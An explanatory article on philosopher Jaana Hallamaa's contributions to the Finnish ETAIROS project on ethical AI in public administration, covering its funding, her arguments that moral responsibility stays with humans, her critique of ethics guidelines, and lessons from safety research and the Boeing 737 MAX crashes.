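# Jaana Hallamaa, the ETAIROS project and the ethics of AI in Finnish public administration

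## What was ETAIROS, and what was Hallamaa's part in it?

ETAIROS (Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society) was a Finnish research project on the ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI), above all by public authorities. Four universities and VTT, Finland's state-owned technical research centre, carried it out from 2019 to 2025. Its funder was the Strategic Research Council (SRC), a public body within the Academy of Finland (now the Research Council of Finland) that supports long-term research on large social problems. Jaana Hallamaa, professor of social ethics at the University of Helsinki, took part as a moral philosopher. She wrote for the project on moral responsibility, ethics guidelines and what AI designers could learn from safety research, and she co-wrote a policy brief for Finnish decision-makers.

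### Jaana Hallamaa

Social ethics is the study of moral questions about institutions, communities and acting together, rather than private conduct. At the University of Helsinki, the subject belongs to the Faculty of Theology. Hallamaa was born in 1958, took her doctorate in theological ethics and philosophy of religion in 1994 and became Professor of Social Ethics in August 2002, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2016). The university's staff list for social ethics gives her the same title but is undated, so it does not show whether she still holds the chair in late 2026.

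Much of her earlier work concerned medicine and research. She took part in projects on genetic risk and on decisions in health care, and from 2005 to 2008 she and Raimo Lahti led a research group on the ethical and cultural conditions for stem cell research. She was vice chair of the education ministry's advisory committee on research ethics from 2001 to 2007, and chaired ETENE, the national advisory board on health care ethics, from 2014 to 2018. Later she joined the Ethics Advisory Board of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI). FCAI says the board helps researchers, on request, think through ethical, social and legal questions in their projects. It does not issue formal ethical approvals.

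From 2011 Hallamaa concentrated on theories of action and social action, drawing on the Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela, whose work she called "profound but not particularly easy-to-grasp". In 2017 she published *Yhdessä toimimisen etiikka* ("The ethics of acting together"). According to a review in the journal *Tieteessä tapahtuu*, *Vakuuttava teoria toimijuuden vaalimisen etiikasta* (2018), the book's theory starts from the idea that people are agents, meaning that they are intentional (they set goals and pursue them), rational (they understand how causes lead to effects) and capable (they can act on their goals, with varying success). The reviewer found the theory convincing and the book unusually readable.

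Hallamaa had spent years studying what it takes to be an agent, and how several agents can act together and answer for the result. Her first paper for ETAIROS took up this subject, whereas a specialist in algorithms might have started with the properties of a system, such as its error rate.

### What the project set out to do

On 19 June 2019 the Strategic Research Council (SRC) chose twelve new consortia, three in each of four programmes, and granted them about €51 million, as it announced in *SRC decided on the projects to be funded in 2019* (2019). One panel judged the applications' scientific quality and another their social impact. ETAIROS belonged to the programme on the changing role of public authority and the potential for steering society (STEER). Following a government decision, the SRC had also made a stronger ethical dimension in research a priority in its call for applications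 across all four programmes. ETAIROS suited that call well because it combined machine learning with moral philosophy.

The consortium set itself four aims, which the Research Council of Finland publishes on its page for the project:

- to develop an approach, grounded in theory and evidence, for steering the development and use of AI and its effects on society
- to produce knowledge of the challenges, opportunities and barriers that ethical use of AI meets in particular settings
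- to produce tested design and machine-learning processes for ethical AI
- to produce empirically justified ways of governing the use of AI

In short, the researchers wanted to know how to design and use AI ethically, and how to regulate it. They kept their four aims when the SRC renewed their funding in 2022.

ETAIROS's status report *Eettinen tekoälyn hyödyntäminen yhteiskunnan ohjauksessa* (2019) is the fullest early account of the plan. It dates from when the project had barely begun, so it describes intentions rather than results. It is useful because it shows which problems the consortium thought worth solving.

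One problem was that choices of software and training data can bias a system so that its decisions discriminate by gender or ethnic background, and the system's complexity makes the bias hard to find. Another was deliberate misuse, and the consortium gave election interference and illegitimate surveillance of citizens as examples. The consortium also saw a gap in the research. Many studies had sketched guidelines for ethical AI, but only a few had examined how anyone applied them or how designers built and introduced particular systems under real conditions. ETAIROS aimed to help fill that gap, which is also the starting point for Hallamaa's later criticism of guidelines.

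The consortium described ethical AI as a socio-technical challenge. In a socio-technical system, people, rules, organisations and technology are so closely connected that none can be understood alone. A program that helps sort benefit applications, for instance, depends on the law that defines the benefit, the data officials have recorded over the years, the staff who read its output and the applicants who fill in the forms. A fault in any of these can produce an unfair decision even when the code runs as intended. The consortium therefore brought together computer science, statistics, law, psychology, moral philosophy, public administration and safety science, among other fields.

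The consortium focused on "limited" AI, built for particular tasks in health care, insurance, public services, industry, vehicles and social media. It thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was not yet in sight. It took its definition of AGI from Pertti Saariluoma, who later held the University of Jyväskylä's ETAIROS grant. He defined AGI as systems with some degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-government. Many researchers instead define it by the range of tasks a system can perform, and a system could do most intellectual work as well as a person and still not meet Saariluoma's definition. The report mentions scenarios in which AGI takes power and humanity comes to an end, but the consortium planned no work on them and instead studied AI used by officials, care workers, companies and soldiers.

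It divided this work into six thematic areas. The first, social stability, dealt with surveillance for public safety. The researchers asked whether anyone could build a system that learns continuously from live data and keeps an up-to-date picture of what people are doing, and whether such a system could be ethical. The area of autonomous systems covered transport and AI as a workmate. On national security, they asked whether existing ethical rules and procedures were good enough for new threats. The area of social and health services dealt with a kind of shared agency between people and AI systems that would support patients' own activity, a theme close to Hallamaa's book. The area of ageing covered home care and sheltered housing from the viewpoints of the client, the family, the staff and the provider. The last area, overall steering and regulation, was to draw the other five together.

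The consortium also planned to involve people outside the universities. It set up Co-Innovation Forums, where researchers worked with ministries, municipalities and other organisations that provide public services, and held the first on 7 October 2019. A second series, the Open Dialogue Forums, was open to everyone. Both were based on the view that officials and citizens know things about a service that its designers do not, and that people affected by a system should have some say in it. The consortium took this view from the literature on responsible innovation, according to which researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, keep questioning its goals, include those with a stake in it and go on learning.

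The plan was less settled on regulation. *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society* (2019), an overview the project presented in Turku that October, lists three difficulties. Different branches of administration need a shared understanding of how to introduce and regulate AI. The levels of government, which for Finland are the European Union, the state and the municipalities, have to coordinate. And "hard" means such as binding law have to be balanced with "soft" ones such as guidelines and self-regulation. The status report adds reasons why soft programmes fail, including unequal access to information and poorly coordinated political goals. The consortium still gave self-regulation a large place in its aims, though it did not yet have evidence of how well self-regulation would work.

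Accountability and legitimacy also matter for any public use of AI. *Accountability* is a duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. If an authority uses an algorithm to help refuse a family's application, accountability requires an official who can give the reasons and a court or superior who can overturn the refusal. *Legitimacy* is the rightful standing of a public decision or authority, both in law and in the view of the people subject to it. The two support each other, but one can exist without the other. An office may explain every decision correctly and still lose legitimacy if people regard the system behind those decisions as unfair, and a popular service may leave nobody answerable for its mistakes.

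### Who ran it, and for how long

VTT's project record, *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society*, lists 1 June 2019 as the start of ETAIROS and 31 August 2025 as its end. The start date is eighteen days before the SRC's funding decision, so it probably reflects the grant's bookkeeping more than the first day of work. The end date corrects the occasional claim that ETAIROS finished in 2023.

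The SRC paid for the project in two phases. It decided on the second on 13 June 2022, and Tampere University dates that phase from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2025. The grants for it appear in Research.fi's *Ethical AI for the Governance of the Society (ETAIROS)*, an entry in the national research database:

| Partner | Role, 2022–2025 | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| VTT | Partner | €962,980 |
| Tampere University | Leader | €489,382 |
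| University of Helsinki | Partner | €330,008 |
| University of Jyväskylä | Partner | €205,458 |
| University of Turku | Partner | €140,406 |

These sums total €2,128,234. VTT received about 45 per cent of the money, almost twice as much as the university that led the consortium. This may be one reason why people have mistaken VTT's manager, Jaana Leikas, for the leader of the whole project. Leikas managed VTT's part from 2019 to 2025, and Forskning.fi, the Swedish version of the database, lists her as the holder of VTT's grant. Jyrki Nummenmaa held the leading grant at Tampere, according to Research.fi.

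Tampere certainly led the project from 2022 to 2025, but it is less clear who led the first phase. The SRC named no leaders when it announced its decision in 2019. VTT lists Tampere as lead in a record that covers all six years, which suggests that Tampere led from the beginning, but VTT may have recorded only the arrangement in place at the end.

Hallamaa's own position is similarly uncertain. The University of Helsinki lists her as project manager of an SRC-funded project that ran from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2025, with Taina Kalliokoski and T. Tekoniemi as participants. The funder and both dates match ETAIROS's second phase, so she almost certainly headed the Helsinki part in those years. The project records for the first phase, when Helsinki's share had the grant number 327352, contain no names. Hallamaa has also managed another research project since August 2019, with Kalliokoski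 and R. Haikarainen as principal investigators. The university does not list that project as SRC-funded, and its starting date is not evidence that she headed Helsinki's part of ETAIROS from 2019.

Kalliokoski was Hallamaa's closest collaborator. Hallamaa's curriculum vitae lists Kalliokoski's research on communality as an example of work that used concepts Hallamaa had developed, and describes a team of current and former students working largely within her framework. Kalliokoski later worked on a podcast about the quandaries of AI, according to the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence can optimise life, but we should accept human fragility*. The two therefore wrote their joint papers with much the same theory of agency, and it would be hard to say which of them contributed a given idea.

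### What Hallamaa wrote for it

ETAIROS funded at least five publications that Hallamaa wrote or co-wrote. She wrote the conference paper *How AI Systems Challenge the Conditions of Moral Agency?* (2020) and the journal article *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022) with Kalliokoski. The other three, all from 2021, are the conference paper *What Could Safety Research Contribute to Technology Design?*, an article in Finnish, and the February ETAIROS policy brief, which she wrote with colleagues from the consortium. The computer-science bibliography *Jaana Hallamaa* lists three more papers from the same years. *Towards Ethical and Sustainable Technology-Supported Ageing at Home in Finland* (2021) is about the Finnish programme KATI and is close to ETAIROS's theme of ageing. *Placing Blame in Multi-agent Systems* and *Improving AI Systems Through Trade-Offs Between Values* both appeared in 2022.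 All three fit the project in date and subject, but that is not enough to show that ETAIROS funded them.

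## Can an AI system share responsibility for a public decision?

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski argued in their 2020 conference paper for ETAIROS that moral responsibility stays with people, however skilfully engineers build an AI system. They began with an account of what makes anyone an agent and took their main argument about AI from Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, two other philosophers at the University of Helsinki.

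### From agency to moral agency

The paper's three conditions of agency match those in Hallamaa's book on acting together: *ableness* (the capability to change things), *intentionality* (acting for a goal) and *rationality*. For Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, rationality requires only that an agent can tell a workable plan from a fanciful one and has some idea of what it is able to do. Their example is a newborn who cries and finds that someone comes. Human agency therefore develops gradually, as the child learns from many such episodes that it can make things happen and later does so on purpose.

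These conditions alone would hardly exclude AI systems. Software that books a trip changes something in the world, takes steps towards a goal and drops plans that cannot work. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, thought in 2016 that most roboticists and many philosophers would already attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to robots. The case against AI sharing responsibility therefore has to rest on the further conditions that morality adds.

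*Moral agency* is the capacity to tell good from bad, to commit oneself to the good and to be answerable for what one does. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski derived the first two parts from Thomas Aquinas's rule that one must do and pursue good and avoid evil. To follow that rule, a person must be able to tell the two apart and be willing to be bound by it. The third part is social, because moral agents belong to a community with a shared history, depend on one another, and praise and blame one another for what they do. Being responsible means acknowledging one's place in that community and doing one's share.

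### The argument from engineered values

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually argue that robots lack a necessary capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to suffer. Engineers can reply that the next generation will have it. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that a robot had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its own values. They still doubted that it would be responsible, because of how it had acquired these features.

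They took this idea from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagined two colleagues in a philosophy department. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's values and install Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of her new life whenever she thinks it over. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their present psychology does not differ, so autonomy must depend partly on a person's history. He calls a value *compelled* when the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be unable to.

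Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent bears moral responsibility only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous in what it does from compelled values.
3. Every AI system has some compelled values, because designers must give it an objective before it will do anything at all.
4. AI systems therefore do not bear moral responsibility for what they do from those values.

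In 2016 Hakli and Mäkelä offered this argument as support for a common intuition and said they had not settled the question. Their 2019 paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argued more firmly that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the autonomy that responsibility requires. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski relied on the 2019 version, but their conclusion was conditional. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, no future advance in AI will make a system capable of responsibility.

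### Does the argument hold?

"Programmed" is an awkward word for a system that has learned from data. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrote that an AI system's values trace back to its initial engineering design, but the developers of a large language model do not write its values down line by line. They train it on a vast amount of human text and then adjust its behaviour with further training, and the result can surprise them. Hakli and Mäkelä had two replies to this kind of objection. The first is that a learning system still needs an objective, such as a reward function (the score that its training pushes it to maximise), and somebody has to supply it. This reply fits some robots better than it fits language models, since a reward function belongs to the training process and the finished model need not have it as a goal. The second is that a value can be compelled even if no agent put it there.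 On that view, values that emerge from training by accident would also count as compelled.

The second reply also casts doubt on human responsibility, because it doesn't require the source of a value to be an engineer, or anyone at all. Nobody chose to fear pain or to want company, and hardly anyone can stop doing so. Hakli and Mäkelä accepted that outside forces shape human character, but answered that the kind of process matters. They described a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values, becomes a mercenary, is sickened by the killing and ends up a peace activist. They doubted that a robot could shed the values it was given as he did.

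But then the question is whether a given system can revise its values, and its origin is only a clue to the answer. *Artificial Persons* (2026) takes this view in defending autonomy for AI systems that lack sentience. Training surely instils some values in a language model, but a standard of autonomy that ruled out instilled values would be too demanding for people as well. The paper proposes testing whether the system has ends that it can articulate, defend and revise on reasonable grounds. Current language models can do something like all three within a conversation. In ordinary use, though, the conversation doesn't change the trained model, so a value that it gives up under argument today will usually be back tomorrow, whereas the mercenary's change of heart lasted. On this point Hakli and Mäkelä still have a good case against most present systems, if not against every possible one.

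Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, objected more broadly that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, although such agents are much harder to build under some theories than others. Many philosophers also reject Mele's premise about history. Harry Frankfurt held that people are responsible when they identify with the motives behind their actions, however those motives arose. On that view Beth is responsible for her new life, which many readers find hard to accept. Those readers have a reason to take history seriously, but Beth is an imperfect model for AI because the brainwashers destroyed values she already had, and a new system has none to destroy.

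Companies raise a different difficulty, because people commonly blame a company itself for what it does, even though its founders designed it for a purpose and gave it rules for making decisions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List discussed the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List would hold the company responsible. In his view, any entity can be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it does. An AI system could in principle meet the same conditions, even though engineers made it. Parents do much to shape their children, but people do not normally hold them responsible for what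 those children do as adults.

Hakli and Mäkelä are at least consistent here, because they also deny that groups are morally responsible. They argue that a group's members set its purpose and keep control of its actions, so the members are responsible. Readers who want to blame the ferry company itself will find this hard to accept. List conceded that wanting someone to blame does not prove that an AI system is responsible, just as a hurricane does not become responsible merely because no human is. He did not claim that existing AI systems met his conditions.

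One can also defend Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's conclusion without Mele. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argued that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and owns them. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, whereas a person who misjudges the temperature is mistaken, because the judgement means something to that person. Keshet argued that language models are like the thermometer in this respect and left responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Because this argument rests on a missing capacity, it is open to the engineers' old reply. Keshet also assumes the point in dispute, that a system that produces text by statistical prediction cannot thereby come to mean anything by it.

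Hallamaa and Kalliokoski relied on the borrowed argument about engineering, but their own account of the moral community may support a stronger one. Blame works among people who can be hurt by it, make amends and go on living with those they wronged. Vallor and Vierkant argued similarly in *Find the Gap* (2024) that hardware and software lack the moral and emotional experience that would make them vulnerable to being held responsible.

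### Working with a machine is not joint action

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski, again following Hakli and Mäkelä, argued that an AI system cannot share responsibility with people. They rejected some philosophers' proposal that people and machines form hybrid agents in which each part carries some of the blame. In the philosophy of social action, two or more individuals act jointly when each intentionally does a part, truly believing that together they will achieve an end that each of them has. Each is then responsible for the joint result, both individually and together with the others. An AI system cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot be a full party to joint action.

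The definition of joint action mentions intentions, beliefs and ends, but the argument depends mostly on the further claim that every participant is responsible. A small child who helps to bake a cake seems to act jointly with a parent, yet nobody would hold the child fully responsible for a kitchen fire. So one might accept that an AI system takes part in joint action in some minimal sense and still deny that it shares the blame. That position would be enough for Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's purposes. Köhler suggested a simpler account, in which people use AI agents as instruments and are responsible as users.

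### The queue for the doctor

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski give the example of software that assigns doctor's appointments. Its designers can program it to separate urgent cases from those that can wait, and to consider patients' age, social status and signs of vulnerability, which may make the queue fairer. But the software processes these added rules like any other code, and Hallamaa and Kalliokoski concluded that the designers had built a better system without creating a moral agent. Patients who have waited unjustly would rightly blame the people who designed the code.

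This is clear enough when the designers choose the priorities, but in public health care they usually should not choose them. Suppose a regional health authority buys such a system, and a woman with early cancer waits for months because the ranking formula treats a low number of past visits as a sign of good health. Several groups contributed to the delay, and each has a partial excuse. The designers may have followed the authority's specification. The purchasing staff may have had no means of testing the formula, and the nurse who sent out the appointments saw only a list. Legislators set the waiting-time targets and the budget that made a ranking necessary.

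Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three usual conditions for holding people responsible: they had some causal control over the outcome, they could have known what might follow, and they were free to act otherwise. Computing can make all three harder to meet. The entry's classic example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

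A *responsibility gap* exists when nobody can properly be held morally responsible for a harm. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski acknowledged that wider use of AI makes such gaps more likely. Their argument rules out holding the machine responsible, but it does not show that any of the people involved is responsible enough. To ensure that someone is, an authority has to divide the work in advance. On List's account, people answer for an AI system's actions when they knowingly operate it, authorise its use as owners or regulators, or design it or the policy behind it. In the case of the appointments, the nurse, the health authority, the legislator and the designers would each fit one of these descriptions. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) turns the same idea into a procedure in which each of six tasks has a named owner before a hospital starts using a system. The tasks include checking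 the model, checking its output and detecting harm.

Blame is also only part of what the woman is owed. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) reports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between gaps in culpability and gaps in accountability, including public accountability. An authority can owe her an explanation and a remedy even if none of its staff did anything blameworthy. This is compatible with List's proposal that regulators should permit an AI system in high-stakes uses only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take full responsibility for it. A public authority could adopt the second option without settling whether machines can ever be moral agents.

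In 2020, Hallamaa, the sociologist Karoliina Snell and other colleagues wrote *Ethics in AI research*, an FCAI blog post that was not an ETAIROS output. It addresses how far back the designers' share of responsibility reaches. The post distinguishes researchers' duties to society, to the people they study and to the scientific community. Serving society includes publishing results that governments and the public may not welcome. The people studied are easy to overlook in AI research, because they often appear only as entries in a register and may not know that anyone has used their data. Researchers owe other scientists honesty and care. The post leaves open whether researchers must foresee later applications of their work, and where research ends and application begins. It suggests that assessing the social impact of research projects might help.

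### What AI does to the people who remain responsible

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also claim that AI can weaken the three conditions of agency in human beings. It affects ableness as machines overtake people in one field after another, because people may think less of their own abilities and employers may come to see them as an unnecessary cost. Recommendation systems affect intentionality because they select or rank the goals that users see, often without the users' knowledge. Algorithms weaken rationality when they spread false or one-sided information, since a sound decision needs a reliable picture of the facts.

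For a public official, the danger is practical. A nurse who has not ranked patients by hand for years may no longer notice a bad ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that American judges have used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them. It also describes how the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not object because they assumed the cruiser's advanced defence system had given its crew better information.

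Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's evidence for this second claim is weaker than their examples. They cited psychological research in which people felt less in charge of their actions when a computer assisted them, but feeling less in control does not mean being less able. Computers can also strengthen judgement by finding patterns in data that no official could analyse by hand. Much depends on whether staff have the time, training and standing to disagree with the system. If they do not, a rule requiring human approval of every decision leaves the nurse answerable for a ranking she had no real chance to question.

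## Why did Hallamaa find ethics guidelines too weak, and what did she propose instead?

If people remain responsible for AI systems, they need to know how to act well. By the early 2020s, governments, companies and professional bodies had published many ethics guidelines to help them. In *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics*, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski (2022) argued that these guidelines had had little effect, partly because their writers misunderstood how ethics guides practice.

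Applied ethics is moral inquiry into practical problems in a field such as medicine, business or technology. On the *deductive model*, it derives what to do in a case from general principles. An engineer might start from fairness and work out what it requires of a program that ranks job applicants. This is hard because the principle alone doesn't settle whether, for example, men and women should succeed equally often or the program should make mistakes about them equally often. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) raises the same problem about human oversight, since an engineer may know that it matters without knowing who should do it or at what stage.

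Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's main example was the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from an expert group appointed by the European Commission. The guidelines start with ethical ideals, followed by advice for moral reasoning, criteria for choosing goals, and checklists for practitioners. The last step is to judge the choices and their results. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski also found that people are described in the document both as economic competitors who want Europe to outdo the United States and China and as bearers of European humanist values. The expert group reconciled the two descriptions by assuming that ethical AI would sell better. In *Conflicting values*, an article for KAN, a German workplace safety body, Hallamaa suspected "wishful thinking" in the EU's similar claims about its planned AI regulation.

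Hallamaa and Kalliokoski thought the draft AI Act of 2021 had the same weakness. Its drafters had adopted the idea of risk, which is central to safety research, but they deduced how to handle high-risk systems from legal and ethical principles instead of treating safety as a property of whole systems. Hallamaa still called the EU's risk-based approach more warranted than ever in the article for KAN.

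### Do codes of ethics change what engineers do?

The main evidence that ethics guidelines don't change decisions comes from an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* It tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The others read that its culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, most of which came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure".

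The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, similar to Volkswagen's diesel scandal, participants could agree to write software that evades a test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski overstated this finding when they described it as a negligible influence on the engineers' work. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do in imaginary situations, and warned that a larger sample might reveal an effect. In a scenario about collecting user data, 8 of the 29 students who saw the code chose the first option, against 15 of the 34 who did not. That gap could be due to chance or to a real effect that a sample of 63 students is too small to establish. McNamara and colleagues also cited six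 earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

No one enforced the code in the experiment, either. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski mention that guidelines lack means of enforcement, and this alone may explain the result. A principle can fail because nothing happens to people who ignore it, even if they could easily work out what it requires. The experiment's result doesn't distinguish this explanation from Hallamaa and Kalliokoski's.

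Later researchers have mostly asked practitioners about their work. Deng (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 such studies from six years. Awareness had grown and companies had adopted more guidelines and toolkits, but practitioners still lacked training, reliable support from their organisations and help suited to their daily work. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites surveys in which developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but felt pressure to put performance and innovation first. So guidelines now reach more of the people who build AI than they did when Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wrote, but there is much less evidence that this has improved the products.

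Developers have also begun to write ethical rules for AI itself. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) studied 40,079 files that software projects use to instruct AI coding agents, and found statements matching a recognised ethics principle in 39.4 per cent of them. These rules avoid the vagueness of the older guidelines because they are concrete, requiring the agent, for example, to ask a human for approval or report honestly on its work. But they mostly concern the software's developers and maintainers and rarely mention society. Some may just be good engineering practice, and it is still unknown whether the agents obey them.

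### What bioethics had already learned

The same problem arose in bioethics decades earlier. Ventilators and artificial kidneys kept alive patients who would once have died, some of whom never regained consciousness, and doctors needed guidance that their own tradition did not contain. Philosophers and theologians offered principles for them to apply, an approach known as *principlism*. If the answers were deduced from theory, a Kantian and a utilitarian should tend to disagree about cases, and two utilitarians should tend to agree. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski report instead that bioethicists with rival theories made similar recommendations, while those who shared a theory sometimes made different ones. This is a good argument against the idea that grand theories decide cases, but a weaker one against more modest principles, since the rivals may have agreed because they all accepted those principles.

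In the 1980s critics proposed *casuistry*, which reasons from individual cases towards general principles. Suppose a family asks doctors to switch off an unconscious woman's ventilator. A casuist might compare her with a patient who had clearly refused such treatment in advance, where most people would agree that stopping was right. But the comparison can't settle her case unless one already accepts the principle that a patient's earlier wishes matter.

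Many bioethicists therefore settled on *mid-level principles*, which are less abstract than a moral theory but still apply to many cases. The best known are Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Bioethicists also borrowed *reflective equilibrium* from the political philosopher John Rawls, which means going back and forth between principles, facts and judgements about cases, and revising any of them until they fit together. The doctors might begin with a rule that only written refusals count, learn that the woman had often told her family she would not want to live like this, and widen the rule.

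Hallamaa and Kalliokoski wanted AI ethics to become flexible in the same way, though they saw that this would be harder. Medicine has health as a shared aim, long-established professions, and familiar roles for doctor and patient. AI has no single purpose, and most of its developers work for companies in a competitive market.

They also saw the success of bioethics as a warning. Universities now run about a hundred master's programmes in the subject, and health authorities and drug companies employ the graduates. Employees take on their employer's loyalties, so an ethicist inside an institution may suggest improving a practice that an outsider would demand it end. A seat on a committee, such as the one Hallamaa had chaired, can also give an ethicist's advice more weight than their scholarship or clinical experience justifies.

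Yet the same history can support the opposite lesson. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski acknowledge that bioethics made ethical review a standard part of medical research, and that nobody can now run a study without at least a nominal check. Institutions made this change, and it depended on committees that could refuse permission. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski asked whether AI ethics committees would help, but did not answer.

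### The proposed remedies

Hallamaa and Kalliokoski held that ethics can influence conduct by improving people, imposing rules, or making decent behaviour advantageous. They thought AI ethics had relied mostly on the first two and wanted to develop the third. To do this, they recommended systems theory, safety research, the theory of change and impact management.

Systems theory treats AI as one part of a socio-technical system. Such a system has *emergent* properties, which arise from the relations between its parts and cannot be found in any one of them. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti gives the example of an American algorithm that used patients' health spending to estimate how ill they were, and rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable guide to illness among people who can get care, but people with poor access may be very ill and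 have spent little. The fault therefore arose from the relation between the algorithm and an unequal health service.

Safety research offers methods for dealing with such faults. Safety researchers first looked for the causes of accidents in broken machinery and then in human error. After the nuclear and chemical disasters of the 1980s, they turned to organisations, and later to whole systems. They seldom discuss ethics, but preventing injury is a moral aim. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski expected designers to take to this practical work more readily than to moral philosophy.

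In *What Could Safety Research Contribute to Technology Design?* (2021), Hallamaa had already picked out three approaches from this field. *Normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and in which one failure quickly sets off the next, however careful the staff are. Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* study places such as air traffic control centres, where people do dangerous work with very few accidents. They have found that staff treat small faults as warnings and, in an emergency, let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank. The two approaches can lead to different advice. A benefits office that followed Perrow might decide not to automate its decisions, while one that followed the high-reliability researchers might automate them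 and organise the work with great care.

The third approach, *just culture*, concerns people who make or report mistakes. Staff who expect punishment hide their errors, so nobody learns from them. An organisation with a just culture protects those who make honest mistakes but still holds people to account for recklessness. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) similarly tries to bring safety engineering to AI and describes how to begin. Managers should keep incident handling separate from performance reviews, decide who will judge incidents and allow appeals. A nurse who can safely report a strange ranking of patients may spare the next patient a harmful delay. But protecting the nurse must not let the health authority avoid answering to the patient who has already waited too long.

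The other two remedies deal with the effects of AI on the world. To build a *theory of change*, planners start from a long-term goal and work backwards, stating their assumptions at each step. The evaluation researcher Carol Weiss coined the term in 1995 for work on community programmes. A town that buys a chatbot so that more people will claim benefits is assuming that people miss out because they lack information and that they would ask a chatbot for it. If they stay away out of shame, even a chatbot that works perfectly will not help. *Impact management* means continually measuring the good and bad effects and who is affected.

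Hallamaa and Kalliokoski knew that such exercises can turn into paperwork. They cite an AI conference that required researchers to describe the wider effects of their work. The task was difficult, the researchers had little guidance, and they may have felt pressure to stress the benefits. Even so, Hallamaa and Kalliokoski thought that the habit of asking about these effects might do some good.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

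The fullest example in Hallamaa's work on safety is the crashes of two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in autumn 2018 and spring 2019, which killed 346 people. *Tekoälyteknologiat ja turvallisuus* ("AI technologies and safety"; Hallamaa, Haikarainen and Kalliokoski, 2021) discussed both. In each crash, a faulty sensor gave the flight-control software false readings. The pilots did not know how Boeing had changed the system, so they could not work out what was wrong and had almost no chance of correcting it.

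The sensor was only the last in a series of causes behind the crashes. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing's engineers had made mistaken technical assumptions, that its managers had been unwilling to be open, and that official oversight had been weak. Boeing was competing for market share and wanted to cut costs, speed up technical checks and spare airlines expensive extra pilot training. The company therefore did not present the changes to the control system, which allowed it to say that the aircraft was much the same as before. After the crashes, authorities grounded almost 400 aircraft for more than 20 months.

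Hallamaa and colleagues concluded that business models which bypass safety lose money. Their best example is Boeing, yet the prospect of losses did not deter its managers. They surely knew that crashes are expensive, but the savings were immediate and the losses were only a future possibility. Aviation also had long experience with the methods that Hallamaa recommends to AI designers. Dobbe, who discusses the same crashes, observes that Boeing's culture encouraged unsafe choices despite the industry's emphasis on safety. Commercial pressure can evidently override safety methods as well as ethics codes, and it took an official order to ground the aircraft.

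The crashes are also an imperfect example of AI, because the flight software was conventional automation that followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. The case clearly shows what can happen when a company conceals how a machine works from the people who must correct it. It is less useful for understanding systems whose behaviour even their makers cannot fully predict.

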